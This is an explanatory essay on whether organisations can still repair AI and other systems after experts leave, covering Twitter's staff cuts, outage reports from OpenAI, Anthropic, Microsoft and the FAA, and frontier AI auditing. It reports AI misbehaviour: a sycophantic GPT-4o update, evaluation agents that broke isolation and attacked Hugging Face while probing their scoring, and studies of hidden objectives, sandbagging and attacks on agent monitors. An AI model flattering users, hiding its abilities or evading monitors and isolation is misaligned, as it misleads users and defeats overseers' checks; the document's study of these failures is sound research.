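Twitter kept running after it lost most of its staff. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its employees a week later. Many more resigned when he demanded longer hours. In April 2023 he told the BBC that the workforce had fallen from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. People could still post, read and search for most of this period, although many users and former employees had expected the site to collapse within days or weeks.

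One reason is that the departing engineers had left some of their knowledge in the system. Matthew Tejo, who had worked on Twitter's reliability, explained in *Why Twitter Didn't Go Down* (2022) that he and his colleagues had automated much of the routine work, including replacing failing servers, and had kept enough spare capacity to survive large failures. Similarly, in the car factory that Levitt and colleagues studied, improvements to the plant helped workers who had not made them. Tejo's account also suggests that the first months after engineers leave are a poor test of whether a system can run without them, because few of the conditions they did not plan for have occurred yet.

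On 6 March 2023, links and images on Twitter stopped working for many users after the company changed the interface that other programs use to reach its data. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had assigned only one engineer to the project. Musk wrote that a small change had "massive ramifications" and called the code "extremely brittle". The remaining staff restored the service the same day, so Twitter still had enough people to diagnose and fix a serious fault.

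Another failure shows how hard it is to attribute such trouble to departed staff. In December 2022 Musk had servers removed from a Twitter data centre in Sacramento within days, although a manager had told him that a safe move would take six to nine months. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes months of instability afterwards. Musk told Isaacson he had not known that the code referred specifically to Sacramento in 70,000 places. Twitter evidently still had someone who understood that the move was risky, but Musk overruled them.

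Outsiders cannot measure the total effect of Twitter's staff cuts. The site had outages before 2022 too, and no public record allows a fair comparison of how often it failed or how long repairs took before and after the cuts. The company also reduced some of its services and infrastructure, which left less to maintain. Users could not easily tell whether the machine-learning models that choose which posts to show were getting worse, because a poor selection of posts is a much less obvious fault than a broken link.

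Twitter may also have employed more engineers than it needed to keep the site running, since many had worked on new products. Musk's cuts are good evidence that a well-automated service can survive losing most of its staff. They are weaker evidence that the particular people who left did not matter, because a staff of 1,500 could still include someone who understood each critical part. A company with only one engineer who knows its document feed has no one else who does, and if the company fails after she leaves, its case is much less likely to become famous.

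## Incident reports: what it took to diagnose and repair deployed AI systems

Companies rarely publish accounts of what broke after they lost their only expert on a system. The most detailed reports on failures of deployed AI systems come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose engineers had built the systems. Those engineers still needed up to several weeks to find and reverse some faults, often after users had complained. Neither company attributes the failures to missing staff, and in the best-known case experienced staff noticed that something was wrong but their employer overruled them.

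### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the likely cause. In one stage of training, OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor responses that agree with the user. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.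 Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who talk with each new model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the staff's vague impression against good test results and user feedback. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

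Like Polanyi's medical student, the testers could not say exactly what they had noticed. Their reaction is good evidence that experienced people can notice faults that tests miss. But OpenAI needed to give more weight to the testers it had, so their reaction doesn't show that it had too few. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. If they often do, the company could not have delayed every release that felt slightly off.

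The repair was fast. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published an explanation on 2 May, but still called its account of the cause an early assessment. Like the insurer in the earlier example, OpenAI could restore a working version before it fully understood the fault.

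### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Restoring an old version is harder when engineers do not know which change to undo. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 because the three infrastructure bugs mentioned earlier overlapped.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. Engineers introduced the other two with changes on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine adjustment to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, reaching 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it, so some people had constant trouble while others saw nothing unusual.

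Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's adjustment, which seemed ordinary. Their usual tests had not detected the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, especially those users had not submitted as feedback, and more staff would not have changed that.

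#### A workaround that hid a second bug

The hardest of the three bugs was in the compiler for TPUs, the Google chips that Anthropic runs some of its models on. To produce each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate word and picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely word sometimes disappeared from the candidates, and added a workaround.

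In August 2025 the engineers found the cause. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so the steps could produce different results for which word was most likely. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. In certain configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

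This second bug was hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Anthropic's engineers eventually reduced the problem to a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but worked on ordinary processors, and sent that code to the compiler engineers who had developed the approximate method.

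Fixing this fault therefore took knowledge from two groups. Anthropic's engineers knew how Claude chooses words and what had changed in August, and the compiler engineers knew the method that was failing. This fits the earlier conclusion that most engineers can forget how a compiler works as long as its maintainers do not. If the people who developed the method had been unreachable, Anthropic could still have avoided the bug by switching to a slower, exact method. It made that switch anyway, after finding that the exact method was no longer much slower.

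Keeping experienced staff did not prevent the mistake. The engineers remembered the workaround and had a correct but incomplete explanation of why it was there. Someone who knew less might have been afraid to change it, and the bug would have stayed hidden. The original makers of Fogbank similarly depended on an impurity without knowing that it mattered.

### A bug that reviewers and tests missed

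Anthropic's April 2026 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes another decline in quality with three overlapping causes. By then the company relied heavily on AI to write its software.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that its coding agent, Claude Code, does before answering, because users had complained of long delays. On 26 March it changed how the agent handles sessions that users resume after more than an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less between steps. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. As in 2025, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

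The most informative fault was in the change of 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps a record of its reasoning so that it can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed an idle session, to make resuming cheaper, but a bug made the software clear it again at every later turn. Claude kept losing the reasons for what it had already done, so it repeated itself and made odd choices.

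Several human and automated code reviews failed to catch this bug, as did several kinds of tests and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version customers had. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

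Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the case for AI review, because human reviewers had missed the bug. But it is only one bug, and Anthropic already knew the change was faulty. A reviewer that examines thousands of changes also has to avoid false alarms, and Anthropic does not report how many Opus 4.7 would have raised.

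Anthropic also does not say whether Claude wrote the faulty change or how well the human reviewers knew that part of the code. Those two facts would make the incident much better evidence about lost understanding. As it stands, it shows that a well-staffed company with many layers of checks can release a fault that all of them miss.

As one remedy, Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers use. Many had been using an internal version with features still under test. Engineers can evidently become less familiar with a deployed system without forgetting anything, simply because they work with a different version.

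### Finding the change to undo

Engineers ended most of these faults by restoring an earlier version or setting.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o too eager to please | 24 April 2025 | 28 April, when the rollback began | 4 | Restored the earlier model |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | Corrected the routing code |
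| Odd characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | Undid the change |
| Claude's likeliest words dropped | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | About 10 and 18 | Undid the change, then used the exact method |
| Claude Code set to reason less | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Restored the earlier setting |
| Claude Code losing its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | Corrected the code |
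| Claude Code told to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Removed the instruction |

In five of the seven cases, the engineers could stop the harm by undoing an earlier change, once they knew which one. Some of the methods for finding it would work for almost any competent team. For example, a newcomer with the same tests could have found the harmful instruction of 16 April. Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of tests than before. One test showed a drop of 3%, and they withdrew the instruction immediately.

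A company that expects to lose experts can therefore protect itself by recording every change and making each one easy to switch off on its own. Its remaining staff still need to understand the system, because undoing a change can do further damage if other parts have come to depend on it, as happened at Knight Capital.

The number of days only roughly measures how hard each diagnosis was. Anthropic made the 4 March change deliberately, and users soon complained. The company first tried making the setting more visible so that users could change it themselves, and reversed its decision after 34 days. The first routing bug lasted 30 days partly because it initially affected few people. A depleted team might have taken longer in every case, but it might also have restored the old version sooner if it had been less confident in its own changes.

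### Reading what 1,200 agents wrote

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Unlike in the other incidents, investigators had to work out what a large number of agents had been doing and why. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describe this diagnosis.

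The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

At one minute per item, one person would need almost 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, to read them all. Investigators can divide the work, take samples or search for particular words, but AI tools are an obvious way to sort so much text. An investigator can check a model's summary against a random sample of the originals to avoid the dependence on models that Selsam described.

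METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Counting messages could not have shown this. The conclusion also did not depend on remembering how a component was built, because no engineer had known what the agents would write to one another. For investigations like this one, a company needs people who can interpret unfamiliar behaviour, and keeping the original developers helps only if they are good at that.

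### Outages that people blamed on AI or on job cuts

Commentators have also blamed several large outages in 2026 on AI-written code or on missing staff. The public evidence for these explanations is weak.

#### Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had held an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, took this as confirmation of his warning that AI-generated code would be harder to maintain than to write. The software developer Chris Woodruff writes in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026) that the newspaper had linked outages in Amazon's retail business to AI-assisted changes, and that Amazon issued a correction stating that AI-written code had caused none of them.

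The two claims do not directly contradict each other. An engineer can follow bad advice from an AI assistant and write the faulty code herself, and an agent can run a harmful command without writing any code. Amazon knows far more about its outages than outsiders do, but it also has a commercial interest in AI. Even if AI had written the faulty code, this would not show that Amazon's engineers had lost the ability to repair their systems. To show that, someone would need to know how the engineers found the faults and what slowed them down.

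#### Microsoft

On 12 November 2026, many people lost access to Outlook email and other Microsoft 365 services for almost 24 hours. Less than three weeks earlier, Microsoft had offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 of its 223,000 employees (Stevenson, 2026, *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*). Some people wondered whether recent layoffs were related to the outage (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft's Historic 365 Outage Nears 24 Hours After Deep Workforce Cuts*).

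The timing is the only evidence for this. Microsoft introduced the defect in July, before it offered the buyouts, and employees who receive an offer have not necessarily left. Microsoft also said that the outage had nothing to do with AI agents. The incident is therefore not evidence that AI or lost staff made Microsoft's systems harder to repair, but it does show how difficult a repair can be when engineers can't just restore the previous version.

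The defect was in a fix for the gateway servers, which handle incoming connections. Under certain loads, it made the servers use up their resources and stop responding. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic and less powerful machines, and newer machines with more processor cores were more vulnerable. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Then traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the same gateway while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. At the busiest time of the American day, servers began to fail. Microsoft's systems redirected traffic from the failed servers to the remaining ones, more of them failed, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

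El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that after three hours, engineers had traced the problem to missing servers rather than a surge in traffic. They began reversing the faulty change on some servers about 15 hours after the outage started. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to prepare an update that restored the earlier connection-handling code. They then had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Some restored servers failed again under the waiting traffic.

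In Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage, the main difficulty seems to have been sharing and organizing information rather than a lack of people. According to internal memos described in Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, Microsoft assigned top engineers, who exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats. Amanda Silver, a corporate vice-president, called the experience a "fog of war". The diagnostic data was scattered across several internal systems, and the engineers struggled to keep track of the explanations they were considering and the decisions they had made. Splitting the discussion across chats could also keep an expert's answer from the engineers who needed it.

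#### The US aviation network

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Its communications network had become unstable, which disrupted radio and radar data at 17 of its 22 regional control centres. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026).

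The case shows what can happen when several organisations hold different parts of the knowledge, although this network is not an AI system. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been installing a router at a site in Arkansas. Bedford told Congress that technicians had failed to install it on 21 October. When one returned on 13 November, he did not know that the new fibre-optic line had a defect, and he continued despite configuration difficulties. This sent excessive traffic through a backup copper line, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026).

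L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that L3Harris did not explain why 68 other routers of the same model had been working. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software, but the manufacturer's parent company said it had received no such request. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, complained that L3Harris had not provided the network's logs, while L3Harris said officials could see them at its headquarters since 14 November.

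L3Harris blocked traffic from the Arkansas site and another in Texas, and the network was working again the same evening. Containing the harm did not require the parties to agree on the cause, which they still disputed more than two weeks later.

An organisation that relies on contractors can therefore have trouble investigating a failure even if no experts have left the industry. Duffy asked for an investigation of the contractor, L3Harris, and an audit of the FAA's oversight of it. An insurer that buys its AI assistant from a supplier could face similar disputes, because the supplier may hold the logs and the insurer may have nobody who can interpret them.

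### Whether AI should handle the incidents

Microsoft now wants to resolve outages worldwide within an hour, and plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data on the health of its systems. An agent that brought scattered data together would probably have helped in November. Any harm would come later. If agents handle the ordinary incidents, engineers will get less of the practice that Bainbridge thought necessary, but will still have to solve the rare incidents that agents cannot.

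Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year and agents resolve 95 of them. The engineers would see only the other five, probably the hardest. They might have much more time to study each one, and they could practise on recorded incidents. Whether they became better or worse at diagnosis would depend largely on how they used that time.

Engineers disagree about how far this loss of contact has gone and what caused it, but they argue mostly from opinion and personal experience. Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, thinks it began about ten years ago, when companies started to rent computing from cloud providers and build programs from free libraries. He says this led them to replace specialists in operations and testing with generalists who knew fewer of the details. He considers AI both a cause and a symptom of the problem. If he is right, limiting the use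 of AI in incidents would not bring the specialists back. But commentators who explain an outage within days are often guessing. He attributed the Microsoft outage to a probable network configuration failure, and a day later Microsoft's first report blamed a software defect.

Woodruff is more worried that teams now produce more code than they have time to read carefully. He cites research by Faros AI, which found that production incidents per change rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. By contrast, the rate of reversed changes stayed flat at the company studied by He and colleagues, which nearly doubled its output. The two studies measured different things, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ from others in many other ways, so neither figure settles the question.

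Woodruff uses AI coding tools and runs workshops on them, which makes his argument more interesting than one from someone who simply dislikes them. He concedes that he cannot name a single outage caused by AI-written code, and presents his argument as a warning about a growing risk.

### What a fair comparison would need

The OpenAI and Anthropic reports show that repair depends on finding the change that caused the problem, and that users, tests, records and outside specialists can all help find it. The reports do not show how much longer the same repair would take after the people who knew the system had left, because both companies still had experienced engineers.

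Published reports are also a biased sample. A team that has lost its experts may not notice that the system's answers have become worse, or may restart it until the complaints stop. It may also be unable to explain the fault well enough to write a useful report. The worst cases of lost understanding could therefore be the least likely to be published.

A large company could use its own incident records to compare parts of its systems whose main developers still work there with parts whose main developers have left. It could measure how long engineers took to find the cause of each fault, how many attempted fixes failed and how often the fault came back. It would need to match the parts by age, importance and number of users, because people often leave projects that are already in decline. It would also need to record who had studied each part as well as who wrote it.

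The best test would be a reorganisation that broke up some teams for reasons unrelated to their systems. If the insurer closed one of two similar offices to save rent, and the engineers there left instead of moving, it could compare repairs to the two offices' systems before and after the closure. It should count faults found by customers as well as those found by its monitoring, because otherwise a depleted team that notices fewer faults would appear to have the more reliable system.

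## Auditing: the expertise it needs and the supply of auditors

An outside auditor could check whether a team that has lost people still understands its system only if the auditor can recognise a wrong answer. The people best able to do that have often built such systems themselves, so audits depend on practitioners too. Some companies have begun to give auditors much more access, but governments and independent organisations have few people to send.

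### What an auditor of a frontier model does

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors verify a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits also cover models that only the company's staff use.

Only some of this work requires first-hand experience of training models.

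| Task | What the auditor does | Does it take experience of training models? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking procedures | Compares the records of a release with the company's own rules | Rarely. An auditor from another industry could do much of it |
| Testing from outside | Writes prompts, runs tests and looks for failures | It helps, but skill at testing probably matters more |
| Examining training | Studies the data, the reward signals, changes made during a run and intermediate versions of the model | Yes, to notice what is unusual or missing |
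| Interviewing engineers | Asks why they made a choice and follows up vague answers | Yes, if the choice was technical |
| Judging the company's argument | Decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Partly. It also takes statistics and research judgement |

The last column is a judgement based on what each task involves, since no trial seems to have compared auditors who have trained models with those who have not. For example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users. Any careful auditor could have confirmed that the update passed its tests, but one who had worked with reward signals would have been more likely to ask how the new signal, based on users' ratings, might weaken the others.

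Real reviews use several kinds of evidence. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a later review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected that a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall risk. A good statistician who had never trained a model could have made that objection. METR also thought the report had overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up research, and noticing that takes knowledge of the field.

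### Whether skill or access makes the difference

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in training would rate highly. They then tested whether four teams of researchers, who had not been told this objective, could discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all did so within the few days they had. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not discover the objective.

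The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been weaker or unluckier than the others. The trial also doesn't show what people without a research background would have found in the same files.

A later trial gave one team more access partway through. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid some of their ability during tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. A team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

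After 160 person-hours of testing the models and examining their internals, the team had classified one of the five correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average.

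With the extra access, the auditors found that training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The training also improved some of the honest models, so the auditors could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. A company that only wants to stop a model from hiding its ability could use this kind of training without knowing whether the model was hiding anything.

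We can't conclude much about access in general from the improvement from one to two, because it is small and the team also had more time. Taylor and colleagues point out that models deliberately trained to sandbag may be harder to detect than models that learn it by accident. Still, the trial shows that a few specialists can fail badly even with several weeks of combined work and a good deal of access.

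*Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) provides better evidence about differences between people. In the study, 71 auditors looked for failures in generative AI, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant raised the average share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 auditors found nothing in either condition. Among the other 36, the average therefore rose from about 8% to 28%. Successful attempts were rare, so some of the 35 may have been unlucky. But adding auditors who find nothing would do little to make up for a shortage of good ones, even if they all had the assistant.

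A skilled auditor can sometimes find a lot quickly. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI in a later three-week exercise. METR has an interest in presenting its work as successful, but these exercises suggest that a few people with the right skills and access can be more useful than a large team without them.

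### What the law and the companies' promises require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which has not taken effect yet, requires companies to design AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do. Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not clearly specify how much overseers must understand. The overseer will often be someone who uses the system, such as a recruiter, so the article does little to ensure that anyone can repair the system. The World Economic Forum makes the related criticism that a law can guarantee someone the power to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should.

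Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's auditor registry could make auditors easier to find, but it will not train new ones. Both states are creating work for auditors sooner than they are increasing the supply of auditors.

Companies can also pass existing audits without showing what their staff understand. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, auditors for this standard check whether management processes exist, not what staff know. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a much broader scope, but its list of risks to audit omits the gradual loss of human skills.

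#### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrow kinds of information from its reports, but cannot veto publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

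According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic requires evaluators to have expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. For Anthropic, expertise includes being able to tell when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned with its developers' intentions. The sandbagging trial suggests that very few people can do this reliably.

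Other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator. Anthropic pays for this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

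#### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough, and plans a further eight weeks or so in 2027.
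- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can get source code, training data and intermediate model versions where their work requires them. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though not solely because it is unfavourable.

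The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall far short of the access Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. Their dismissal gives them a reason to be critical, but the published terms support their view on this point.

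Restrictions on interviews make it especially hard for auditors to detect lost understanding. If OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, it can send the one engineer who understands a component, and Apollo may never learn that nobody else does. Anthropic's terms seem better on this point, since its staff may share most information with METR as they would with a colleague.

### How many auditors there are

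Governments and evaluators publish budgets more readily than numbers of auditors, so any total is a rough estimate. The US government's centre for testing AI, until recently called CAISI and now CAISSI, receives $10 million a year. If each employee costs $300,000, including equipment and overheads, that pays for at most 33 people. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That would be roughly 100 people, not all of them technical.

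The EU AI Office also writes guidance and enforces the law, so even its full headcount would be a poor measure of how many people there could audit a model. The six METR staff at Anthropic and the six Apollo staff at OpenAI give some idea of the scale of independent evaluation. If METR, Apollo and similar organisations each have a few dozen technical staff, the total across governments and independent evaluators is probably in the low hundreds. This is a guess, and the number who could lead a difficult audit must be much smaller.

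Britain is adding capacity. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government announced another £120 million for AISI in October. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds that a further £40 million will fund a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

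Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the American centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A bill in Congress would double the centre's funding to $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

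Independent organisations have grown, at least in funding. METR said in August that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, seven times what the American centre receives in a year. In January 2026 Miles Brundage launched AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. He had led OpenAI's policy research and its team on readiness for advanced AI, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

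### Why auditors and developers compete for the same people

Brundage's move shows that auditors can gain expertise when someone leaves an AI company. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, also moved into oversight, as head of AI safety at the American centre. Both men would appear as losses in a count of departures from AI companies, although they went on to work on overseeing such companies.

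However, auditors do not always benefit when someone leaves an AI company. The American centre chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

Companies can also pay more than government. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. CAISI's job notice, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, describes a "severe shortage of candidates". A company may also try to buy the auditor. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Unless more people learn the work, larger audit budgets will partly just move experts between employers, and the fall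 in junior hiring makes it harder for people to learn.

An audit firm that hires a company's engineer also does not gain all the expertise the company loses. If the insurer's engineer joined an audit firm, she would bring her general skill at diagnosing faults, but her knowledge of the insurer's document feed would be of little use. She should not audit her old team's work, because she would be judging her own decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. This protects independence but keeps some of the best-qualified people out of work that is already short of staff.

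Her general skill may also fade if she spends years reading other people's training records without training anything herself, much like Bainbridge's plant operators. Kratsios wants experts to come to government for "tours of duty", which would keep their knowledge current. But someone who expects to return to an AI company has a reason not to offend one. Auditors could instead maintain their skills by training small models of their own, though this would not teach them everything about a very large run.

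### Making engineers explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to examine what a company's staff understand, whereas most audits examine a model or the company's procedures. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Auditors choose a contribution, such as a new dataset or a change to the training procedure, and study its code, results and history before telling the people responsible that it was chosen. They then call a meeting at short notice so that those people don't have time to learn what they should already know.

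The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail, all without AI's help. No one person has to know everything, but at least one must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. In one of the proposal's fictional examples, a team describes the architecture well but fails on a deeper follow-up question. In another, a team passes despite taking a shortcut, because it understands exactly what it left out.

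If the team fails, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its right to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. The team can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal.

#### When the expert has left

If the person responsible has left, anyone who keeps building on that person's work must show within a set time, such as two months for important systems, that they understand it. During the transition, auditors can give a conditional pass, which requires a current team member to learn the missing material.

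This rule is sensible for research, but it is too narrow for deployed systems because it covers only people who *extend* a departed expert's work. If the insurer's only expert on the document feed leaves and nobody changes the feed, nobody has to show they understand it, even though the assistant depends on it every day.

The audit also tests what people understood when they made the contribution. Engineers could pass and then forget the system, or fail even though they have since learned it thoroughly. Repair depends more on what the current staff understand now. A company that runs old systems should therefore also audit parts that have not changed for years.

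#### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot examine everything, so Bodkin and colleagues suggest a random sample. If a share $f$ of contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one failure is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of passing. The chance that 17 audits all pass is $0.75^{17}$, or about 0.8%, so the auditors are 99% likely to find at least one failure. If failures are rarer, 17 audits are much less informative.

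| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance that 17 audits all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 42% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 17% |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 0.8% |

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17 for a 99% chance of finding a failure. Auditors' skill therefore matters as much here as in tests of models.

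A sample of audits large enough to find one failure can still miss most of the others. If a company makes 1,000 contributions in a quarter and 250 would fail, 17 random audits will find about four. That is enough to show the company that understanding has declined widely, but the audits will probably miss the one orphaned component that causes the next incident. To find that component, auditors have to choose what looks risky, such as a component whose main developer has just left.

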